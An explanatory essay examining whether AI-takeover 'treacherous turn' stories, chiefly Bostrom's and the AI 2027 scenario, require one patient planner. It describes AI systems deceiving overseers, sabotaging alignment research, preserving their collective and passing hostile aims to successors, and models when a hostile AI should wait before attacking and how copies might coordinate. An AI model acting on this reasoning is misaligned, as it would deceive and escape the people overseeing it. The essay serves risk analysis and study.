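# Do treacherous-turn stories about an AI-built robot economy presuppose a single long-term planner?

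## The buildout story and the objection to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of human society against people's wishes. In one family of takeover stories, the systems first help build many robots, factories, chip plants and power stations that people want and pay for. The systems behave well throughout this buildout, then attack once the machines can keep them running without human help. Sceptics object that such stories presuppose a single patient planner with one hidden aim, whereas actual AI products are numerous, belong to different firms and work on jobs that end. Defenders answer that customers will want AI that can run long projects, and that this demand will produce such a planner.

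### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the central event of these stories, the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his story, driverless trucks and military drones make fatal mistakes, engineers give them better judgement, and accidents become less common. The public concludes from the accident statistics that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The machine cooperates, and cooperates better as its intelligence rises, so the researchers let it out.

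Bostrom argues that the lesson about smarter machines may hold only up to some level of ability. Below that level, an AI with aims its makers did not intend has good reasons to cooperate. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*, a weak agent gets more through trade than it would through force, and its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. A strong agent faces neither limit. The treacherous turn is the AI's switch from behaving well while it is weak to acting against people once it expects to succeed.

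Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about which kind of AI one has, if a deceptive AI can pass nearly every test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI that shares its makers' aims passes a given test 99% of the time, and an AI that is biding its time passes 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single pass multiplies the odds that the AI shares its makers' aims by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Even a hundred independent passes multiply those odds by less than three.

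Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might let its programmers terminate it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust their next system more. In another of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for years it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Both examples differ from the lone schemer that the phrase "treacherous turn" brings to mind, because the first AI's goal outlives it and the second AI had no hidden plan during the years it was helpful.

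### Why a hostile AI would wait

The AI in Bostrom's account waits because people could stop it. The buildout stories add a more practical reason, which is that people keep it running. AI systems need chips, electricity to power them, and eventually replacement chips. Human workers provide all of these, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined the relevant threshold as a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the population would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data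 centres and power plants. Later it would have to find substitutes for whatever ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

Her definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run power stations but people still did the work, and those people suddenly died, the systems might not have enough robots to keep the grid running. A hostile AI would therefore benefit from having machines installed throughout its supply chain, and the easiest way to get them there is for people to want them. The definition also refers to a *population* of systems and doesn't require them to form one agent or share a plan.

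AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, but not before taking over. Cotra allows that they could seize and keep control while still relying on people for physical work, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. So an AI would have to wait for the robots only if it meant to do without people altogether.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

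*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed version of the story, with dates for its events and two endings. The leading AI company slows down in one ending and races on in the other. The treacherous turn happens in the race ending.

The company is a fictional American one called OpenBrain, and during 2027 its AI systems take over its research. Agent-4, the model that arrives in September 2027, emerges from training with drives to succeed at tasks and gain influence, and with almost no concern for what people want. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, the work meant to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of the year AI far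 outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public by mid-2028. Hardly anyone needs persuading, and a summary on the scenario's website describes wide deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways". The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where the government waives red tape and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. The zones produce some weapons and consumer goods, but most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. By the end of 2028, they produce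 a million new robots a month. Without trade, the zones would double in size in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes them grow faster.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop arming. The agreement rests on Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that replaces both national systems and supposedly serves both nations. It actually carries out a private bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, whose aims differ from each other's and from anything people intended. More zones open around the world. Poverty ends, and most diseases have cures. People take each week without treachery as further reason for trust, an inference that Bostrom's argument undercuts. Consensus-1 waits unusually long to act because more power improves its chance of success. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and is spreading into land where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a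 dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, explained the delay on the podcast AXRP, in episode 50 (2026). He said the AIs are in no hurry because they lose little by waiting. The main risk is that people take back control, and by then the AIs rate that risk as extremely low. They use the time to make sure they have a self-sufficient base. He put the point of no return at the end of 2027, so in this telling the AI has effective control before the first robot zone opens, and the robots add the ability to survive without people. He did not defend the exact length of the wait, which the team had given little thought. He is also unsure about the massacre, and put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under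 50%, since it would give up so little by keeping them alive.

*AI 2027* describes one possible scenario in enough detail for others to argue with. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals it assigns to the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable, told readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but their median estimates were later.

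Those dates have since moved back and then forward again. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The following month, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect an AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. These forecasts are about research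 and office work, and a company could automate all of its research without bringing about the production of a million robots a month.

### The objection

A reader could accept every date in the scenario and still doubt the character at its centre. Set out as an argument, the doubt has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The buildout story needs one agent, or many copies acting as one, to steer the construction and choose the moment to attack.
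2. That agent must keep the same aim for years.
3. Real AI deployments are fragmented among many owners, or short-sighted, or confined to tasks that end.
4. So the story describes something that nobody is building.

*AI 2027* does have a unified planner of this kind, partly because of how it was drafted. Lifland told AXRP that one company seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024, and that the team kept a single leader because a large change would have required revisions throughout the text. He now thinks a close race is more likely.

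No single model in the scenario lasts long enough to keep one aim for years. The aim passes from Agent-4 to Agent-5, and then in diluted form to Consensus-1. The premise is therefore best read as a claim that the aim persists, whichever model holds it. This reading does not obviously help the defender, because an aim that has to survive two redesigns has more chances to get lost. When asked why Agent-4 succeeds in passing on its goals where human engineers failed, Lifland pointed mainly to the far greater amount of research it can do on the problem. He added, less confidently, that copying goals a system already has may be easier than instilling new ones.

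The premise about real deployments combines claims that can be true separately. A dozen vendors could each sell a power-plant controller that plans decades ahead, so the systems would be fragmented but not short-sighted. Or one firm could run every robot on earth through copies of a model that each last an hour. Each copy is an *instance*, meaning one run of a model with its own context, started for some piece of work and later ended. Someone who opens a chatbot in two browser windows, one to plan a holiday and the other to check a tax form, is running two instances of the same model. By default, neither instance's context includes the other's conversation.

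A *bounded task* is work with a fixed scope, budget and end. A hospital might use an AI system to plan its move to a new building, and after the move the system has no further goal. The sceptic pictures the robot economy as many such tasks. One system schedules turbine repairs for a utility, another tunes the machines in a chip plant, and a third routes lorries. None of them has a later goal to wait for.

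The sceptic's conclusion is only about today's products, and it would be a fair complaint against someone who said that those products are plotting a takeover in this way. *AI 2027* is about products that do not exist yet, so the sceptic must also assume that nobody will build a long-term planner.

### The counter-reply

Defenders of the story attack that further premise. They can grant that much of today's AI does bounded work and argue that the market will not leave it there:

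1. Automating long projects selects for agents that can work over long horizons.
2. Such agents will have long-range goals of their own.

*Selection* here means pressure from training, developers and buyers that keeps some kinds of AI behaviour and discards others. Cotra's forecast is part of the case for it. She expects that once AI can handle every stage of its own production, AI companies, chip plants and the makers of chip-plant equipment will race to automate, because automation will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. A buyer in such a race has an obvious reason to prefer a system that can take a new chip plant from site survey to first wafer over one that needs new instructions every day. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains for this ability directly. It pays people billions of dollars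 to record themselves working through long tasks, and it later scores a thousand copies of a model together on how much research progress they make.

The buyer is paying for a long *task horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. If an accountant takes three hours over a tax return, a system that finishes it correctly in four minutes has done a three-hour task. METR publishes such measurements for software work, and *AI 2027* relies on them: the length of coding task that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

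A treacherous turn also needs a long *goal horizon*, which is how far into the future an AI cares about outcomes. This can differ widely from how long its work takes. A bricklayer may spend two years on a cathedral and care about nothing beyond Friday's wages, while someone else may spend ten minutes planting a walnut tree for her grandchildren. An AI like the bricklayer could build the entire robot economy and have no reason to turn on anyone when it was finished.

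The counter-reply therefore depends heavily on its claim about goals, which is hard to defend because of how training works. Developers score a model over an *episode*, a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end. A driving test is an episode in this sense, since the examiner marks forty minutes of driving and nothing the candidate does next year can change the result. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns outcomes after the scoring stops, so by definition it earns no reward within the episode. Defenders have to explain why training would produce such a goal.

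*AI 2027* describes how a model could acquire a drive for influence through training. Gathering information, accumulating resources and impressing people help with many tasks, so the model learns to pursue them as means. At first it works out each time how they serve the task. That reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model is left pursuing resources and influence for their own sake. This drive has no natural end date and could carry over from one task to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their account "best-guess speculation" and allow for a different result, in which training on long projects produces a model that wants to finish each project and wants nothing afterwards.

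Even if both steps succeed, they produce several long-range planners rather than one. A utility's system and a chipmaker's system might have incompatible goals for the world in 2050. In *AI 2027*, two planners become one through the bargain that creates Consensus-1. On AXRP, Lifland considered whether the AIs of three companies could cooperate if all were misaligned. He said "probably, but unclear", because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

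## What the story requires at each stage

The story has four stages (winning trust, building, waiting and turning), which differ greatly in how much memory, stability of aim, concealment and coordination they require. The sceptic, however, treats the buildout as a single operation that needs one planner throughout.

### Winning trust and building

To win trust, a hostile AI has to do useful work and pass tests without revealing its aim. It must understand that a bad result could lead people to retrain it or shut it down. Its aim must also persist through any training during this stage. An AI that becomes hostile only later needs none of this, because at this stage it has nothing to hide.

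Concealment does not require each instance of a model to remember what earlier instances did. All instances share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Those weights could dispose every instance to behave well while people can stop it and to attack once they cannot.

Researchers have built small AI systems that switch behaviour in this way. TrojAI, a US government research programme, studied hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's evaluation team set up simple environments containing an observer, with rewards that favoured a treacherous turn. Agents that learned by trial and reward never developed one, but the team could easily add the behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training an agent to imitate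 examples. So a model can store the switch without making any plan, but here the team had to install it deliberately. The agents were far simpler than today's language models, so their failure to develop the behaviour unaided is weak evidence about what larger systems would learn.

A stored switch also has to trigger at the right moment. In a game, an agent can use one signal to detect whether anyone is watching, but no signal that simple shows when a robot economy can do without people. An instance would have to examine the power grid, the chip plants and the robot fleet, and judge whether an attack would work. It would need to know a great deal about current conditions to do this, even if it didn't need memories of its own past.

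The story requires the least at the building stage. A helpful AI and a patient hostile AI both lay out the factory, order the parts and correct the faults, the first because that is its job and the second because it wants the factory. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that once a model in training is behaving well in order to protect its goal, the content of the goal no longer affects its behaviour.

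During construction, drawings, contracts and maintenance logs also record earlier work, managers decide which plant to build next, and suppliers deliver parts because someone pays them. Hundreds of AI systems with different owners, each doing one job, could therefore build a robot economy that none of them had planned. The sceptic's premise is too strong for this stage, because the people paying for the factories can direct the construction.

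Secret work would be an exception. If a later attack depended on hidden controls in the machines, the systems that built the machines would have to install those controls without disclosing them. But customers may ask for much of what an attacker would want, since a factory that runs unattended and takes remote commands is cheaper to operate.

### Waiting and turning

Waiting requires more of the AI's goals than building does. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith argues that an AI's goals must extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and use it. Its later behaviour must also follow the plan it chose earlier. People often fail at this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

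An AI can have a goal that extends beyond the training episode but is still too short-term to make waiting worthwhile. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that trains in ten-minute episodes and cares about getting gold coins over the next six months. If it cannot escape for at least a year, it has no reason to scheme to escape.

Concealment becomes harder as instances multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten million instances run each day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing the aim. On average, that would happen once every hundred days, or about eighteen times in five years. People might carry on despite these warnings, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, but a plan that depends on this is weaker than one that produces no warnings.

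The turn demands most. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could bring it about
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
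- the ability to carry on without people.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. They also found that killing everyone is harder than causing a catastrophe. Detonating all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed. A finished buildout would give the AI machines for that work and a way to survive without human labour, but the AI would still need the objective and would have to hide its intentions until it attacked.

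If the attack needs several AI systems, they have to act at nearly the same time. A power company's system that attacked a month early would warn everyone else. Carlsmith points out that a story with several attackers must explain why all of them are hostile, and why they make a deal with one another rather than with people. These conditions are hard to meet, but they need to hold only briefly. Systems that already shared an aim could form the whole plan in the final week, with no memory of the years of construction.

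### When waiting beats attacking

Whether a hostile AI should wait depends on how its chances change. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack would succeed now, and p₁ the chance that it would succeed after T years. Let d be the chance, each year, of losing the opportunity. Developers might retrain the AI or replace it, someone might detect its aim, or the aim might change by itself. The opportunity lasts for T years with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, so waiting is better when

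p₁ × (1 − d)ᵀ > p₀

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in five years. Waiting is then better as long as d, the AI's chance of losing the opportunity each year, is below about 0.59. So the AI can do better by waiting even if that chance is somewhat above one half.

If d is 0.5, the opportunity lasts five years with probability 1/32, and multiplying by 0.9 gives an overall chance of 2.8%. That is nearly three times the chance from attacking now, so a rational planner would wait, even though the plan would fail more than 97 times in 100. Arguments about an AI's incentives can therefore show that a planner would wait, but someone who thinks the takeover is likely must also show that the plan would survive.

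Waiting helps the AI only because its chance of success rises. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines an AI whose circumstances never change. At each step it receives a fixed reward and runs a fixed risk that people will shut it down for good. It can end that risk by seizing control, which always succeeds but brings a one-time loss. Suppose the reward is one unit, the risk is 1%, and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the one before. Cooperating for as long as possible is then worth about 50 units, and seizing control at once is worth about 99 units minus the loss. The AI should therefore seize control if the loss is below about 49 units.

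An AI whose odds of seizing control stay the same over time should attack immediately or never. Waiting would only add risk, and an attack that isn't worthwhile today won't be worthwhile tomorrow. A treacherous turn therefore requires odds that improve with time, and in the buildout story they improve because people keep installing machines that an AI could use.

The waiting rule depends on two assumptions absent from Saklakov's model. One is that the AI does not discount time, so winning in five years is worth as much to it as winning today. If it valued winning 10% less for each year of delay, the discount would affect its decision in the same way as an extra 10% yearly risk of losing the opportunity, but would not affect whether the plan survived.

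The other assumption is that the prize is all or nothing. Carlsmith describes a model that wants at least one paperclip to exist. If it can make a dozen today, a small chance of ruling the world later adds almost nothing, whereas a model that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept very poor odds of ruling the world. He also imagines a second-tier company's model, which foresees an AI uprising but expects so many rivals that its own share of the power would be small. If that model expected to get a tenth of the prize by waiting and all of it by succeeding today, the largest d at which it should wait would fall from 0.59 to 0.36.

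The rule also leaves out the option of making a deal with people. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines that option. An AI too weak to take over could reveal its hostility or stop sabotaging safety research, and in return people would set aside money for whatever it values. An AI that is easy to satisfy could do better by taking such a deal than by attacking or waiting, provided it believed that people would pay.

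### Passing the aim to later models

Few models would stay in service throughout a five-year wait. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page describes retirement as a regular event that follows the launch of newer models. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, less than two years after releasing it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of retired models, so retirement would not erase a hidden aim, but a model cannot act on that aim while its weights are in storage.

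If developers replace a model ten times during the buildout, and each replacement independently preserves the aim with probability 0.9, the aim survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.99 per replacement, the probability is about 90%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much the aim's survival depends on small differences in reliability. Ten replacements in five years means two a year, and at 0.9 each they would make d about 0.19 even if nobody detected anything.

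A hostile model that expects to be replaced also has less reason to behave well for the sake of a future takeover. Carlsmith imagines three successive models, of which only the third will be able to escape. Good behaviour in training may protect the first model's goal during its own training run, but it doesn't put that goal into the third model. For that, each model would need some influence over how people train the next.

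Redwood Research thinks later models are unlikely to share the aim by default if each model's goals are more or less a random draw from the many that would produce good performance. If each model wants power for itself in particular, an earlier model gains nothing from a later one's pursuit of power. Developers could also change the training data between models to make a shared aim less likely. A successor might reward an earlier model for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance.

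However, goals may not be that random. If similar training methods tend to produce similar goals, a later model could acquire the goal without any help from an earlier one, and a goal missing from the sixth model could reappear in the seventh. The 35% figure applies only if each model has to get the goal from the one before it.

### How long the wait might be

Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient can differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra held to her forecast that this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave a median of fifty years. He put the chance of it happening in the next twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% or 20%.

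Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching robots reach the market. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to take longer because it is hard to match human hands, which are full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects another ten to twenty years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

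Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. She expects training on a very broad range of material to produce many physical skills at around the same time, as it did with language skills such as coding, conversation and essay writing. A general-purpose robot could then work in mines and power stations without a separate research effort for each job. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that in roughly five years AI could conduct research better without people than with them. The resulting systems could probably learn physical work from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be to install AI in enough places and make enough robots for it to operate.

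In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast manufacturers could make those robots. They put the 2025 output of humanoid robots at about 16,000. If robots become useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027, they conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main shortage would be of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028 with superintelligent AI in charge, whereas Denain and Rivière assume human managers and leave out robots that build other robots.

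The size of a robot fleet depends on how long the robots last as well as how many are built, which is why Lee stresses repair. Factories that make ten million robots a year can sustain a fleet of at most ten million if each robot lasts one year, but a hundred million if each lasts ten. Lee observes that a human body can work for decades.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that capable systems could recover the rest by experiment. Her reply is persuasive for the buildout story,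 where AI systems have been running the plants for years before the people disappear. It is a weaker answer to Lee's point about repair.

The wait could also end before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which AI directs a thousand unskilled people through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. He agreed that AI could run a society through human bodies a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

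Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to track that number as it falls. If AI came to need only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers. If Lee's dates are right, even that opportunity is probably decades away.

The length of the wait, T, affects the planner's prospects more than any other quantity in the rule because it is an exponent. The table keeps the invented chances of success at 1% now and 90% later.

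| Length of wait | Waiting beats attacking now if d is below | Plan succeeds if d = 0.1 | Plan succeeds if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.89 | 73% | 58% |
| 5 years | 0.59 | 53% | 29% |
| 10 years | 0.36 | 31% | 10% |
| 50 years | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

If Lee is right about the dates, a planner that started today would do better to attack at once than to wait fifty years at either value of d, though it would almost certainly fail in both cases. The sceptic's objection is much weaker if the buildout takes two years, because the AI can be less patient and people have less time to discover its aim. Carlsmith expects people to want AI to perform tasks such as growing a company over five years. A goal with that horizon would be long enough to motivate a two-year wait but not a ten-year one.

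T also starts when an AI first acquires the aim, which may be long after construction begins. A model that became hostile in the eighth year of a ten-year buildout would have only two years to wait.

A faster buildout doesn't necessarily mean fewer replacements, though. If construction speeds up because AI is improving quickly, developers may also release new models more often. An aim that passes from model to model would have the same 35% chance of surviving ten replacements whether they took two years or twenty.

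## Many separate systems instead of one agent

When developers replace one model with the next, they divide the supposed planner over time. A buildout would also divide it at any given moment, because many companies would be running many AI systems at once. The sceptic tends to treat this as one fact, but AI systems can be separate in three ways:

- Different companies or countries may own them.
- They may run on different models, even within one supply chain.
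- They may be different instances of the same model.

Separate owners, different models and separate instances of one model each create a different obstacle for a hostile AI. Separate owners keep their data apart, and each owner can shut down its own systems. Different models may have different aims. Instances of one model start with the same dispositions, but each has access only to its own context.

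### One robot factory

A factory that makes humanoid robots might buy gears from one supplier, motors from another and chips from a third, each using AI systems to schedule its machines and quote prices. The factory would have its own systems for ordering parts, inspecting them and planning shifts. The robots' vision and movement software might come from yet another company. Once sold, the robots would go to a mine, a warehouse or a power station, where the operator's systems would assign their work.

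Suppose 50 companies take part, each running four AI systems, and each system starts 100 instances a day. The sceptic could count 50 owners, 200 systems or 20,000 daily instances. But if all 50 companies rent their AI from the same three developers, the factory depends on only three models. The gear maker's sales system and the factory's purchasing system might have identical weights.

Renting of this kind is already common. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which specialist suppliers provide AI agents as a service to companies that lack the expertise to build their own. (An agent here is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the results.) The team consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that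 few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another. Coding tools are an exception, since a main agent often gives parts of a job to several temporary agents. Elsewhere, one agent typically hands a customer's query to another and then stops, so often only one is active at a time.

As of mid-2026, the sceptic's description of deployment was largely accurate. Reid and colleagues expect it to become less accurate, because agents will increasingly deal with the agents of suppliers and customers. They also point out that people lose control as those dealings spread. A company can govern every agent on its own premises, but it needs agreed rules for dealings with suppliers' agents, and on the open internet there may be no authority at all. Separate ownership would make it harder both for hostile systems to act together and for anyone to stop them all.

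### Rival companies and countries

*AI 2027* leaves out most of this variety. Scott Alexander defended this by arguing that AI would improve so fast that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. In a long response to the scenario, Gatlen objects that the same reasoning would also rule out DeepCent, the Chinese company that stays about two months behind OpenBrain. Gatlen expects several American companies to stay close to the front as well, because rivals could study the leader's released models and hire its staff, and a government would hesitate to anger the largest technology firms by favouring one of them.

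Several leading companies would probably mean several leading models, but rivals can end up with the same one. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, and DeepCent deploys the stolen model and trains it further, so for a time two hostile countries run versions of the same model. The two countries' later AIs still need the bargain that leads to Consensus-1.

### Agent-4 as a single entity

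The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a more basic criticism in 2025. 1a3orn argued that Agent-4's copies share the same weights and are also causally linked into one entity, as if all their work took place in a single context. 1a3orn finds that future implausible because developers have no real need to join contexts, since a model can do a great deal of useful work in thousands of separate runs that exchange nothing. 1a3orn also expects that a single agent running for far longer than it ever did in training would be more likely to drift from its trained behaviour or become incoherent.

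*AI 2027* only partly supports this reading. When OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 thinks that", they mean the whole collective, not a particular instance. But Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies with several kinds of long-term memory. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents that work for one person, one company or one type of job. Agent-5 is much closer to a single entity. Its 400,000 copies share one global memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind", although some clusters run separately to protect government secrets.

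Whether developers need to join contexts depends on the work. A maintenance system that forgot every earlier repair would keep making the same mistakes, so its owner would want it to keep records for later instances. The owner would have little reason to share those records with a competitor, even one using the same model. The need for memory would therefore tend to connect instances within a company but not across companies. *AI 2027* largely avoids this separation, because AI acts as central planner in both the American and the Chinese robot zones.

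### A collective that protects itself

In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly in their work. But the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as do medium-sized groups within it. *AI 2027* compares this with human organisations, and explains that survival and influence help a group achieve its other goals, and that groups that neglect them tend to lose out to groups that don't.

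The comparison is reasonable up to a point. An army can defend itself with soldiers who accept that they may die, and a company can outlast its founders. So a group of AI copies could in principle protect itself even if no copy cared about its own survival.

However, human organisations last partly because their members have something to lose, such as a salary, if the organisation closes. An AI copy that is indifferent to being shut down lacks that reason to keep its group going. Competition also needs time and many competitors. Companies have been going bankrupt for centuries, but Agent-4 exists for only a few months, and its groups depend on OpenBrain for their computing power.

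Employees want promotions, take credit for each other's work and leak secrets, so a large conspiracy among them would be hard to keep quiet. Copies of one model might have fewer conflicting interests. If so, a collective of copies would be easier to hold together than a company of the same size, provided the copies could organise themselves.

*AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that they could do so without special training. In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, yet large organisations of Agent-2 copies are "not very effective". OpenBrain fixes this by training Agent-3 on work that many copies must do together, and later trains Agent-4 in giant virtual corporations.

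That training rewards a group for its results within an episode. It might well teach copies to help one another, but it doesn't directly reward keeping the group in existence after the episode ends. A unified collective also doesn't have to be hostile. The Agent-3 collective makes some effort to give Agent-4 the values OpenBrain wants, and fails for much the same reasons as the human staff.

### An aim that every copy shares

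The strongest reply to the sceptic is that instances of a model could share a hostile aim without forming a collective. If the aim were part of the model's weights, every instance would have it from the start. One instance might schedule turbine repairs and another route lorries, with no messages between them and no memory of earlier work. If each considered whether to act against people, both might reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. Shutting down either one would achieve little, because the next instance would start with the same aim.

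Reid and colleagues describe the general problem, which does not depend on hostility. When a company runs many instances of one design, they can all share a single flaw and fail in the same way at once, which would be very unlikely in a workforce of people who think independently. In the shared-weights argument, a hostile aim is a flaw of this type. This is a reply to 1a3orn's point about contexts, because such an aim could last for years in systems whose contexts nobody ever joined.

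Identical weights do not guarantee identical aims, though. The gear maker's sales system and the factory's purchasing system have opposing aims on price, even if both run on the same model. Copies of a model that desired power could also have conflicting aims, depending on what the model counts as itself. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, distinguishes between counting each conversation as a separate individual and counting all instances of a model as one. If a model wanted power for "me", its copies would be natural allies if "me" meant all instances, but possible rivals if it meant a single conversation.

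Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a little evidence on this. *AI identity is not tied to its model* describes its writer's surprise, after reading *AI 2027*, that agents there did not particularly identify with the weights they ran on. One agent, Pith, wrote about moving from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer, as something it had experienced. Such posts depend heavily on the instructions and notes that users give their agents, so they reveal little about what the underlying models would do. But they suggest that an agent's stored notes can matter more than its weights to how it describes itself.

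Shared weights help least in deciding when to act. Suppose each instance will attack once it puts the chance of success at 90% or higher, and the true chance is currently 80%. The instances see different information, so their estimates vary. If the estimates follow a bell curve around the true chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 2.3% of instances will already be above 90%. In a population of a million, roughly 23,000 would attack too early and warn everyone else.

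Capable instances might foresee this and hold back until they knew that others were ready. To know that, they would need messages or some signal that they would all interpret the same way. The argument from weights also applies only to instances of the same model, so it gives an instance no reason to think that a rival company's model has the same aim or would join an attack.

### Choosing alike without talking

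Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well copies of a model can agree when they cannot communicate. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, they gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had an incentive to give the same answer as another participant of the same type, and a third group had an incentive to give a different one.

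When the aim was to match, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Copies also agreed more often than people did when they had no reason to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the results. Much of the copies' success seems to come from having the same habits rather than from recognising one another.

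An agreement rate of 72% is impressive for two copies but poor for a large group. The rate is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. That sum lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so at a 72% rate, the most popular answer gets between 72% and 85% of the choices. If a thousand copies had to choose a day for an attack at that rate, 150 to 280 of them would choose a day other than the most popular one. More capable models might do better, and a question with an obvious answer would help.

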